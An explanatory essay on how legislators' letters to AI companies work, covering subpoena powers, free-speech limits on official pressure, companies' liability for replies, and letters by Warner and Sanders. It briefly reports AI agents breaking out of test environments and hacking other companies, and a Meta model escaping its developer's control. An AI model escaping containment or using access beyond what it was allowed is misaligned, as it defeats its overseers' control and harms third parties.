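# Legislators' Letters to AI Companies as a Means of Improving Safety Practice

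## What a legislator's letter is and what stands behind it

A legislative letter is a written request from one or more legislators to a company, which has no legal duty to comply. Such letters are part of oversight, the work a legislature does to find out how laws, agencies and industries are working. Since 2022, members of the United States Congress and the British Parliament have used letters to press companies for safer artificial intelligence (AI). They have mostly pressed the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The legislators have asked how companies test their models before release, how they guard them against attack and misuse, and whether they are keeping the safety promises they made to governments. US federal law does not yet require most of what the legislators ask for.

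Companies also receive other documents that resemble a letter but bind them differently. A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, enforceable by penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) quotes a 1957 ruling in which the Supreme Court described responding to one as an "unremitting obligation". An invitation to a hearing is only a request, but an executive who accepts it faces members' questions in public and, before some committees, under oath. A regulator's order rests on a statute, and the agency can ask a court to enforce it. An open letter from a campaign group or employees has neither law nor public office behind it, so its signers cannot introduce a bill or question a witness if they are ignored. By August 2026 more than 1,100 technology workers had signed one urging the US government to support international work on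 managing the pace of AI development, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

Committees of Congress generally ask for information before they order it, because asking is quicker and many recipients comply at least in part. *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) gives the example of a two-year House investigation of drug prices, in which companies handed over 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without being subpoenaed. But the committee could have compelled those companies, so the example is weak evidence of what a lone member can get by asking.

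### Who can turn a request into an order

Letters from Congress all have the same legal standing. Until a subpoena is issued, a request from a committee chair, who largely controls the committee's hearings and investigations, is no more enforceable than one from the newest member of the minority party. But in 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that an individual member's request to a government agency was not properly oversight, because the member could not enforce it. Rapallo replies that a chair's power to issue a subpoena later does not change the legal status of the chair's letter today. The office moderated its position in 2019, after Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican senator, objected. The dispute concerned requests to agencies, but the same reasoning applies to companies.

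A company's lawyers will probably care less about that equality than about what the signatory can do next month, and here the two chambers differ. Most House chairs can authorise and issue a subpoena alone, though many must first notify or consult the ranking member, the senior member of the minority on the committee. A Senate chair usually needs the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. For some of the committees with an obvious interest in AI companies, the rules collected in the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) come to this:

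| Committee | What a subpoena needs |
|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | The chair alone, after notifying the ranking member; consultation 72 hours ahead where practicable |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | The chair alone, after notifying the ranking member; consultation 24 hours ahead where practicable |
| House Oversight and Government Reform | The chair alone |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | The chair, if the ranking member approves or stays silent for 72 hours; otherwise a committee vote |
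| Senate Judiciary | The chair with the ranking member's agreement, or a committee vote |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | The chair alone, normally after 72 hours' written notice |

Senators take these details seriously. In 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of Senate Commerce, sought the power to issue subpoenas on his own. *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), by the law firm Covington, suggests that disagreement over this delayed the committee's rules. The committee's rule, as recorded in the survey of November 2026, still lets the ranking member force a vote.

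Even a subpoena needs further steps if the recipient defies it. Only the full House can authorise enforcement of a House committee's subpoena. If the House or Senate votes to refer a witness for criminal contempt, a federal prosecutor is supposed to take the matter to a grand jury. Rapallo cites sources showing 23 contempt votes on the floor of either chamber between 1980 and 2022. A letter from a committee chair is therefore several steps removed from any penalty, and a letter from any other legislator is even further removed.

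A member who writes alone can draw attention, speak, vote and introduce bills, but cannot open a committee investigation. In 1978 a federal appeals court wrote, "Election to the Congress does not give an individual subpoena power." A senator has more leverage than a representative because Senate procedure lets an individual delay business, but that leverage bears more directly on the executive branch and other senators than on a company. Members who sign as a group gain no new legal power, but they show the company how many votes a bill might start with. A group from both parties also shows that the issue could survive a change of majority.

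A letter from the minority party is weaker because its signatories do not set the agenda. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction) had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic. As the minority, they could not schedule official hearings, so they called on Congress to hold them, Reuters reported. Minority members can also move that their committee issue a subpoena. Rapallo concedes that such a motion has little chance of passing, but occasionally one does. In 2025 Representative Summer Lee, a Democrat, won enough Republican votes on a House subcommittee to demand the Justice Department's file on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, over the chair's opposition.

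### Committees and individual signatories in Britain

British select committees, the cross-party groups of members of Parliament (MPs) who examine government departments, have the power to "send for persons, papers and records". Hannah White of the Institute for Government explains that the House of Commons delegates this power to them, and that they can use it to compel witnesses within the United Kingdom, with exceptions for the Crown and members of either House. No Act of Parliament sets out this power. If a witness refuses, the committee's chair must report the refusal to the Commons and ask for an order, according to the law firm Fieldfisher in *Declining a select committee invitation*.

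The penalty for ignoring a summons may not deter a determined witness. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, defied orders from a Commons committee and then from the House itself to give evidence on "fake news". In 2019 the Commons found him in contempt and formally admonished him, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief political adviser, as the Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them* recounts. The Commons Committee of Privileges later proposed a draft bill that would make ignoring a committee's summons a crime. A company with a reputation to protect may still find a summons hard to refuse, but mostly for political reasons.

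Individual parliamentarians who sign a letter do not have even this power behind them. In August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a letter whose signatories included 60 parliamentarians. They accused the company of breaking a safety commitment when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The group organised the letter and sent it from its own address, so it falls between a legislative letter and a campaigners' open letter. An MP who wants an official answer can instead put a written question to a minister, though this does not require the company to respond. One MP asked about the same Google model on 2 July 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the government's answer, given five days later, that it expected all signatories to stand by their agreements.

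### The first letters and the first promises

The legislators who sent the early American letters differed in whom they addressed and in what capacity they wrote. On 22 September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic representative from California, wrote to two White House officials, the National Security Advisor and the head of science and technology policy, about Stability AI, which had released its image generator Stable Diffusion for anyone to use without hard restrictions. In the text reproduced by Vote Smart, she urged them to act against such releases with any authority they had, including export controls, and to brief her office on what further powers they might need. On 26 April 2023 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote directly to the chief executives of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Warner (2023) gave them a month to answer 16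 security questions, which covered outside testing, past security incidents and defences against inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules. He chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time (Reuters, *US senator urges AI company CEOs to take steps to address risks*, 2023) but signed simply as a senator. On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as chair and ranking member of a Senate subcommittee on technology and law. Meta had offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days the full model was on a public file-sharing network. The letter (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, 2023) gave Meta nine days to answer nine questions. It is unclear whether Eshoo's officials or Warner's ten companies answered. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the LLaMA letter but reaffirmed Meta's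 commitment to an "open science-based approach" (*Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*).

Soon afterwards companies began to make voluntary commitments, public promises on safety that no law requires, which gave legislators something more definite to ask about. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House, among other things, to test the security of their products before release and to share information, according to The Record's *Senator calls on Google, OpenAI and others to commit to AI safeguards*. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 a group of technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they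 pledged, with some exceptions, to be publicly transparent about how they carry out safety evaluations, according to Fortune (2025). How well the companies have kept these promises is disputed.

Warner used the first set of promises within a month. In August 2023 he wrote to the seven companies that had signed and to six that had not (recipients listed in Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023). He asked the signatories to extend their promises to less capable models, and he asked the other six what they would do about security and transparency. He also conceded in the letters that responsibility for the problem "ultimately lies with Congress".

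Three years later Congress had still not passed the kind of law he meant. When the House Democrats wrote in August 2026, several AI proposals were pending, including a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models, and President Trump had just complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". A letter needs only one member and a few days of staff time, while a bill needs a majority in both chambers and, in practice, usually the president's signature. Letters therefore appeal to legislators who want information before they draft a bill, or who want a company to change something while a bill is pending. They also appeal to legislators who mainly want a press release, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which motive a legislator has.

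### How a letter can move a company

A company faces no penalty for not answering a letter, so the letter has to work through its consequences. The five main ones are publicity, a record that someone warned the company, the prospect of a hearing or a bill, information for agencies and courts, and a written promise from the company.

Publicity is the most immediate consequence of a letter. The National Law Review's *Before the Letter Arrives* (2026), advice for corporate lawyers, warns that congressional inquiries can attract press attention immediately and that a poor response can cause trouble with regulators, investors and customers. The advice concerns committee inquiries, but a single member's letter may get no coverage. Publicity can also bring the company allies. After the LLaMA letter, experts told VentureBeat that the senators were threatening open-source AI, the practice of releasing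 models for anyone to use and modify.

A letter leaves a record that the company was warned, which matters if something later goes wrong. Eshoo wrote that Stability AI "knew or should have known" that people would misuse its model, and Blumenthal and Hawley wrote that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread, both using the language of negligence. Both letters concerned models that had already been released, but a company that has received a dated letter describing a specific danger will find it harder to claim that nobody foresaw the next case. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give such a letter.

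How likely a letter is to lead to a hearing or a bill depends on who signs it. Three weeks before the LLaMA letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified before the subcommittee that Blumenthal and Hawley led, so Meta knew that it could realistically be called to testify there too. A company in that position may turn to pre-emptive self-regulation, meaning voluntary measures that make a law less likely or milder. Legislators can raise the prospect of a hearing or a bill only within the limits that free-speech law places on official threats.

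Letters can provide information to agencies and courts, and can also draw on information from them. Blumenthal and Hawley pointed out to Zuckerberg that Meta was under a consent decree (a settlement with continuing obligations) with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission could have read anything Meta disclosed in a public reply about how it judged the risks of LLaMA. In November 2023, six senators used newly unsealed disclosures about what Meta's executives had known as the basis for demanding internal documents from Zuckerberg on the harms of Facebook and Instagram to users' health, according to the Office of Sen. Dick Durbin (2023).

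A written promise may be the most useful result a letter can produce for safety practice, because other people can check it later. The British letter to Google DeepMind relied entirely on such a promise, which the company had signed at Seoul. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. The spokesperson gave no date for the institute's checks, so the next letter could ask for one.

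## What a letter may lawfully demand and what a reply commits a company to

A member of Congress may ask an AI company for almost anything, but American free-speech law restricts the threats that may accompany the request. Officials may try to persuade a private company to stop carrying someone's speech, but they may not coerce it with pressure that amounts to a threat of government punishment. Jawboning, informal pressure that officials use instead of formal legal power, can be either persuasion or coercion.

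The line between advice and informal censorship goes back to the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island state commission, set up to encourage morality in the young, had sent a book wholesaler at least 35 notices naming publications it found objectionable, including the novel *Peyton Place*. The notices typically asked for the firm's cooperation, said that the police had the lists, and reminded the firm of the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually called soon afterwards. The wholesaler stopped selling the titles. Rhode Island argued that the commission was only giving advice because it could not punish anyone itself, but the justices held that it had run a system of informal censorship through notices "phrased virtually as orders".

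In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Court applied the same principle to a regulator. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees insurers. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she told executives at Lloyd's in 2018 that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated breaches of insurance rules if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment (FindLaw, 2024). A plaintiff must describe conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute. The justices added that people feel less free to disregard an official who has greater and more direct power over them. This favours legislators, most of whom have no direct power over a company.

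The ruling still applies to members of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), they keep the right to express their views but may not use threats of regulation to make a private party punish or censor speech.

### Senator Warren's letter to Amazon

The closest precedent for a letter to an AI company is *Kennedy, Jr. v. Warren* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals considered a senator's request that a technology company change its algorithms. On 7 September 2021 Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon's chief executive that the company was "peddling misinformation" about COVID-19 through its search results and "Best Seller" labels. She singled out the book *The Truth About COVID-19* and called a pattern of conduct at Amazon "unethical, unacceptable, and potentially unlawful". She asked for a public report within 14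 days on how far the algorithms steered customers to such material, and for a plan to stop it. She also asked four questions about how the search results and labels worked. The next day she posted the letter on her website. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and others behind the book sued her for an order to take the letter down, retract it publicly and send no more like it.

The judges refused after weighing four factors that another appeals court had set out at an earlier stage of the NRA's case: the official's wording and tone, her regulatory authority over the conduct, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether she mentioned any penalty for not complying.

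The judges accepted that Warren's language was strong but held that politicians must be free to criticise companies and stir up public pressure on them. She had asked rather than ordered. The words "potentially unlawful" most likely referred to Amazon's sale of unauthorised masks, which she had raised in an earlier letter. Even if they referred to the book, an official may point out a legal risk as long as she does not hint that she will use her own authority to punish. The judges also looked at the whole exchange, because an official who keeps pressing after a refusal becomes more threatening. There was no evidence that Warren had followed up, even though Amazon went on selling the book.

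The judges also counted in the senator's favour that she could not penalise Amazon on her own, and they thought it would have been unreasonable for the company to believe she could. They contrasted her with Thomas Dart, an Illinois sheriff who had demanded that Visa and Mastercard stop serving a classified-advertising site. Dart had cited the federal money-laundering law in his letter and urged the FBI to investigate, and another appeals court had ruled against him.

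Nothing showed that Amazon had changed its algorithms, let alone that it had felt compelled to by the letter. Barnes & Noble did remove the book from its website a day after Warren posted her letter, but the judges thought it was more likely responding to her argument or to fear of a public backlash, neither of which is coercion, than to fear of the government. They called the threat of penalties perhaps the most important factor. Warren had mentioned none, and they found it "hard to fathom" what an unspoken "or else" would have been.

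The trade group NetChoice described the majority's ruling as making the letter "lawful—if ill-advised". One of the three judges, Mark Bennett, agreed with the result but thought a reasonable reader could find parts of the letter coercive. Warren belonged to the Senate majority and sat on a subcommittee that dealt with online commerce. She could have referred Amazon to the Justice Department, pressed for hearings and subpoenas, or introduced a bill in retaliation. Her call for an "immediate" and "public" response could therefore imply a threat. This reading probably matters more for letters to AI companies than it did for Warren's, because the legislators who sign them often sit on the committees that would take up an AI bill.

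In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court kept the four factors, but only as "helpful guideposts". Bambauer (2024) complained in the Cato Institute's review of the Court's term that the justices had left no method for judging future jawboning cases. A legislator's lawyer can compare a draft with Warren's letter and the Rhode Island notices, but cannot be certain whether a draft that falls between them is lawful.

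### Suing a legislator over a letter

Most people who object to such a letter will have trouble getting a court to consider its wording. In the D.C. Circuit's *Association of American Physicians & Surgeons, Inc. v. Schiff* (2022), an association that published material on vaccines sued Representative Adam Schiff over letters he sent to Google, Facebook and Amazon in 2019. He had asked what they were doing about vaccine misinformation and encouraged them to consider doing more. Traffic to the association's website fell afterwards, and Amazon dropped the association from a programme that pays websites for referring customers.

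The court dismissed the case for lack of standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The companies, not Schiff, had made the changes, and they could have had many reasons. Google had told him that its longstanding policy was to withhold advertising revenue from anti-vaccine content. The association also relied on a hearing at which Schiff questioned the companies' legal immunity for what users post, but Facebook and Twitter had announced their new policies before the hearing. The judges found it far more plausible that the companies were responding to public concern about misinformation than to one legislator. A legislator who claims credit for a change at an AI company faces the same difficulty in showing that they caused it.

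Kennedy and his fellow plaintiffs could show an injury only because Warren's published letter had damaged their reputations. An AI company that a legislator threatened directly would find it easier to show one, but it would then have to sue someone who may later vote on bills affecting its business. The legislator might also be immune under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects legislative acts. The trial court in Schiff's case held that the clause covered his letters, and the appeals court did not decide the point. The immunity may not cover every letter, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that it does not extend to a senator's press releases.

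### Two invented letters

Suppose that a minority member of a House committee asks an AI company for the results of its pre-deployment testing, the safety testing of a model before its release. Suppose also that a committee chair tells the same company to withdraw a model by Friday, or the chair will ask the Justice Department to prosecute and will see that the company loses its federal contracts. A court would probably weigh the two like this:

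| Factor | Request for test results | Threat over the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | A request with reasons, and 30 days to answer | An order with a deadline of days |
| Authority | None over the company | Can investigate and issue subpoenas, but not prosecute or cancel contracts |
| How the company took it | Its lawyers discuss whether to reply | Its emails show that it withdrew the model to keep its contracts |
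| Penalty for refusing | None mentioned | Prosecution and lost contracts |

The request for test results is milder than Warren's letter and almost certainly lawful. The chair's letter looks coercive on nearly every count. It could still be coercive even though only the executive branch can prosecute or cancel a contract, because the Rhode Island commission could only recommend prosecution, and that was enough. Offering to drop an investigation if the company withdrew the model would not help the chair, because *Vullo* treats inducements and threats alike.

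A legislator who mentions a bill is in a less certain legal position. Announcing a bill that would make every developer test its models is ordinary legislative work, but threatening one company with a bill unless it gives way is closer to the retaliation that Bennett described. A careful drafter would therefore describe what the bill would require of the whole industry and would not make the bill depend on the company's answer.

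### When a safety request touches on speech

Coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in her separate opinion in *Vullo*. Governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law, so a court must also ask whose speech the pressure harmed, and how. The company might have no free-speech claim if the chair wanted the model withdrawn because it helps hackers break into networks, but it would probably have one if the chair disliked what the model tells users about an election.

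Most requests about AI safety concern conduct, such as guarding a model against theft or testing it for dangerous abilities. After the Supreme Court sent the NRA's case against Vullo back, the Second Circuit granted her immunity because earlier law had not clearly established that regulatory action aimed at other companies' "nonexpressive conduct" could be coercion or retaliation. In February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Granting her immunity did not make such pressure lawful. The justices had already rejected Vullo's argument that she had targeted only business relationships, because the NRA alleged that she used them to punish its speech.

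Some safety requests may raise First Amendment questions. A demand that a chatbot stop giving certain answers affects what people can read, though it is unsettled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output. A demand that a company stop publishing a model, like the one behind the Stable Diffusion letter of 2022, may also involve speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but it is less clear whether it also protects a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Forcing a company to publish its opinions can also be unconstitutional, though a letter that only asks for a report does not force the company to publish anything. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X, formerly Twitter, against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate contentious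 content.

Retaliation against a company for its public statements is a separate danger, and a dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows how hard it can be to identify. Anthropic had insisted on contractual limits on how the government could use its models and had publicly voiced its concerns. In March 2026 the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which allowed it to stop contractors from using Anthropic's products. In August a California court found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the court attributed this designation to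 the contract terms Anthropic had refused, not to its speech. Anthropic has challenged the D.C. Circuit's decision. Both cases concern the executive branch, but they suggest that a legislator who wants to avoid First Amendment problems should write about a company's tests and security, not its opinions or lobbying.

### What a company risks by staying silent or answering

A company can ignore a letter like Warren's for the same reasons that hers was lawful. The judges who ruled against Sheriff Dart thought that a similar letter from someone outside law enforcement would more likely be "discarded or filed away". Contempt of Congress is a crime (2 U.S.C. 192), but it applies only to a person whom either chamber or one of its committees has summoned, in practice by subpoena, and who then wilfully fails to appear, produce documents or answer. A conviction carries one to twelve months in jail.

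Lying in a reply can be a crime. 18 U.S.C. 1001 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the federal government, or to conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme. In Congress, apart from administrative matters and documents required by law, the statute covers only an "investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, so a lone member's inquiry generally falls outside it. The reply does not have to be sworn or subpoenaed. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying in a written statement he had sent to two congressional committees.

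Obstructing an inquiry by either chamber of Congress or a committee is a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1505, punishable in most cases by up to five years in prison. The obstruction must be "corrupt", which includes making misleading statements and withholding or destroying documents for an improper purpose, but politely declining to answer is not enough. In *United States v. Mitchell* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the statute can protect an inquiry before the committee has formally authorised it, so an early letter from a chair may be covered. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta in 2023 as leaders of a subcommittee, which gave their letter a much stronger claim to this protection than Warner's letters that year, which he signed simply as a senator. Before answering, a company's lawyers would want to know whether the questions are part of a committee's inquiry.

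A false public reply to a lone member can still break other laws. Suppose a company replies that outside experts test every model before release and posts the letter on its website, but it skipped those tests for one model. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a material claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, even if the company did not intend to deceive. State attorneys general have similar powers. The company could argue that it was discussing policy with a legislator, not advertising, but that defence becomes weaker if its sales staff repeat the claim to customers.

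Investors also have a claim if a misleading statement was important to them and the company made it knowingly or recklessly. The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the rule's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure silence, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise silence. A company that answers only six of ten questions must make sure that those answers are not misleading without the other four. Courts often dismiss claims over general assurances such as "we take safety seriously" because they are too vague to mislead anyone, which may be one reason companies use them.

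California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, fits safety replies more closely. It bars developers of these models from making materially false or misleading statements about the models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. The larger developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them per violation. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so it would not cover a misleading reply about a chatbot's effect on one child.

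These laws apply more readily to false statements of fact than to broken promises. If a company writes that it will publish its test results and later changes its mind, the promise was deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it. A reply to a legislator is also not normally a contract. SB 53 penalises large developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, so a legislator could strengthen the promise by asking the company to write it into its framework. The company could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish its reasons for any material change.

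An honest company may have good reasons to say little. Information remains a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a member of Congress who receives it in a voluntary reply has usually not promised to keep it confidential. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so outsiders cannot demand the document, but little prevents the member from publishing it. Voluntarily handing over a lawyer's advice usually waives privilege, and people suing the company may then obtain that advice and perhaps related documents. Companies sometimes ask a committee for a "friendly" subpoena, which a lone member cannot issue, so that they can say they were compelled, although some courts have expected them to resist before they can claim that privilege survived. A legislator who wants detail may do better to ask for a summary or a private briefing than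 for the documents.

### The objection that jawboning escapes due process

Due process means that the government must give people notice, a fair hearing and usually a chance to appeal before it takes something from them. In *Bantam Books* the Supreme Court condemned Rhode Island's commission partly because it listed books without notice, a hearing or judicial review. Critics see the same problem in jawboning. If an AI company quietly changes a product after a legislator complains, a court has no order to review, and the customers or outside developers who relied on the product have no chance to object. FIRE (2024), a free-speech group, warned a House committee that federal agencies might restrain AI, or keep new firms out of the market, through such pressure. It proposed that Congress require transparency about agencies' dealings over AI. In later testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee,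 FIRE added that officials must also face consequences. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *DC Circuit Confirms That Congressional Jawboning Isn’t Actionable*, thought it inappropriate for members of Congress to keep urging internet services to target lawful speech, even though the suits against them fail.

The best reply is that a letter deprives no one of anything, and the company can refuse. Legislators would be unable to do much of their work if they had to pass a law about a company before criticising it. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, welcomed *Vullo* but insisted that government must be able to speak out forcefully. Publication also supplies some of the missing accountability, because voters, rival companies and affected users can read the letter and object to it. Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law-Second Amendment-Right to Bear Arms-Blacklisting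 of NRA* reproduces a passage in which the justices relied on the "ballot box" to restrain officials who merely criticise, but called it an especially poor check on threats made behind closed doors.

This reply works well for an open request for test results but badly for a private call asking a company to withdraw a model. It also fails to cover a legislator's threat over a company's security or testing when no speech is involved. In that case the company may have no First Amendment claim, however crude the threat. Its main protection is practical, because the legislator cannot carry out most threats without a committee, a majority or an agency, and the company can publish the demand and refuse.

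## Choosing what to ask for, whom to ask and who signs

A company can refuse whatever a legislator asks, so the most useful requests are ones that the company might plausibly grant and that outsiders could check. Legislators mostly ask AI companies to answer a question, keep a promise, adopt a named measure or stop an activity.

| Request | Cost to the company | How to check compliance | How it tends to fail |
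|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Staff and lawyers' time, plus any harm from what the answer reveals | Compare the reply with the question, then with audits and later disclosures | The company answers an easier question |
| Keep a promise | Whatever the promise costs to keep, plus embarrassment if the company has broken it | Compare the current text of the promise with what the company did and when | The company has revised the promise, or decides for itself that the conditions are not met |
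| Adopt a named measure | Engineering work and perhaps some customers | Test the product, or ask an outside body to confirm | The company adopts only the cheap part, or only what it had already planned |
| Stop an activity | Lost revenue, and ground lost to rivals | Easy for a product on sale, hard for research inside the company | The company refuses or ignores the request |

Requests lower in the table are not always harder for a company to grant. A company may find it easier to add a watermark it had already planned than to disclose how often its models have escaped from tests. But answering a question is usually easiest, and a good answer helps a legislator ask for something more specific next time.

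### Warner's lists of measures

On 16 March 2026, ahead of November's midterm elections, Mark Warner, by then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to 17 companies about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). In 2024 he had sent companies questions on the same subject with a ten-day deadline. Warner (2026) instead asked for six measures from companies that make AI models or editing software and ten from social media platforms and other distributors.

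He wanted the software makers to attach visible watermarks and content credentials (data recording where a file came from) to anything people made with their products, and to require resellers to do the same. He also wanted them to share their detection methods, give journalists and civil society groups a fast way to check suspicious media, and look for impersonation campaigns and warn the victims. He wanted the platforms to screen uploads for credentials and watermarks, keep a public database of fakes that broke their rules, and share information with one another.

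It makes sense to ask the two groups for different things, because a watermark does little good if the platform showing the image ignores it. *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*, from Biometric Update, points out that the recipients' tools covered every stage of making, editing and distributing fakes. But Warner did not tailor the letters. Adobe, Anthropic, Bluesky and Canva each received both lists in full and had to work out which one applied. Much of the software makers' list hardly applied to Anthropic, which does not offer models that generate images, video or audio (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*).

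Some of the wording also made the requests easy to satisfy. Warner asked platforms to "consider" publishing their detection tools, so a company could do what he asked by considering it and deciding against it. He set no deadline and ended by saying that he would welcome each company's "public commitment" to the measures, according to the full text accompanying *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

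None of the 17 companies appears to have published a reply addressed to Warner, though some published plans for the elections. Bernard found that by 10 June OpenAI and Anthropic had issued statements and Google seemed to have updated its elections page. Meta had described how it would label AI content on its platforms but not how it would safeguard its own AI models. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its plans since the previous elections, and xAI had no clear election policies.

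OpenAI came fairly close to one of Warner's measures. It announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that it was adding SynthID, Google's watermark, to images its tools generate, alongside the credentials it already attached. On 31 July OpenAI extended the watermark to audio and let the public check audio files as well as images. But SynthID is invisible, and Warner had asked for "prominent visible watermarks". OpenAI also presented the change as building on its earlier commitments, so the letter may have had nothing to do with it.

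On 21 October, 13 days before he stood for re-election, Warner told reporters that he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 technology companies and that they had "hugely failed" to keep their promise to remove or label election fakes (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). His March letters would have given him better evidence for this claim if he had asked each company to mark every measure on its own list as adopted, planned by a certain date, or rejected for a stated reason. Anyone could then have counted the answers and seen which companies had left a measure blank.

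### Sanders's call for a pause

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, asked for much more on 10 August 2026, when he told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development (Sanders, 2026). He quoted a pledge from each company to show that it had already accepted the principle. He asked no questions and set no deadline.

Quoting a company's own promise is a good way to ask it to stop something, because the company cannot easily call the idea unreasonable. But all three pledges had conditions. Sanders declared that AI had reached "a critical threshold" without showing that any of the three companies had met the conditions in its own policy. The policies themselves support him to different degrees:

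- **Anthropic.** Sanders quoted its 2023 promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The words come from the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and applied if the company's models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures it had set for their level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer commits it to pause regardless of what its rivals do. Sanders could fairly have accused the company of dropping its pledge, but he quoted the old text without mentioning the change.
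- **Meta.** The promise to "stop development" comes from the Frontier AI Framework that Meta published in February 2025. It applies to a model that would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes the framework describes, if Meta cannot reduce the risk. Sanders mentioned that a Meta model had escaped the company's control, but this alone does not meet that test.
- **OpenAI.** Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 does say that OpenAI will "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards. Sanders wrote that the safeguards had to be "in place", which is slightly stronger. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

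OpenAI's pledge was the most promising one to press. A week earlier the company had slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because its own tests could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026). Sanders could have asked whether OpenAI had also halted Astra's development, and if not, why its framework did not require it to. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, the same day Sanders announced a bill on the subject, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. By then the obvious follow-up question was what OpenAI had learned in the meantime that made the release safe.

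None of the three companies had replied publicly when The Next Web published its article on the day of the letter. In a later statement, Senator Sanders's office repeated the pledges and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps.

Even a company that shared Sanders's worries would have had a strong reason to refuse. The technology workers who had signed the open letter on pacing AI argued that no single company could risk slowing down alone. Sanders wrote to three companies but not to Google, so even if all three had complied, a major competitor would have been free to continue. He might have achieved more by asking each company which rivals would have to pause before it would, and how it would want to verify that they had. A company could answer that without giving anything up, and the answers would be useful to anyone drafting a law or a treaty.

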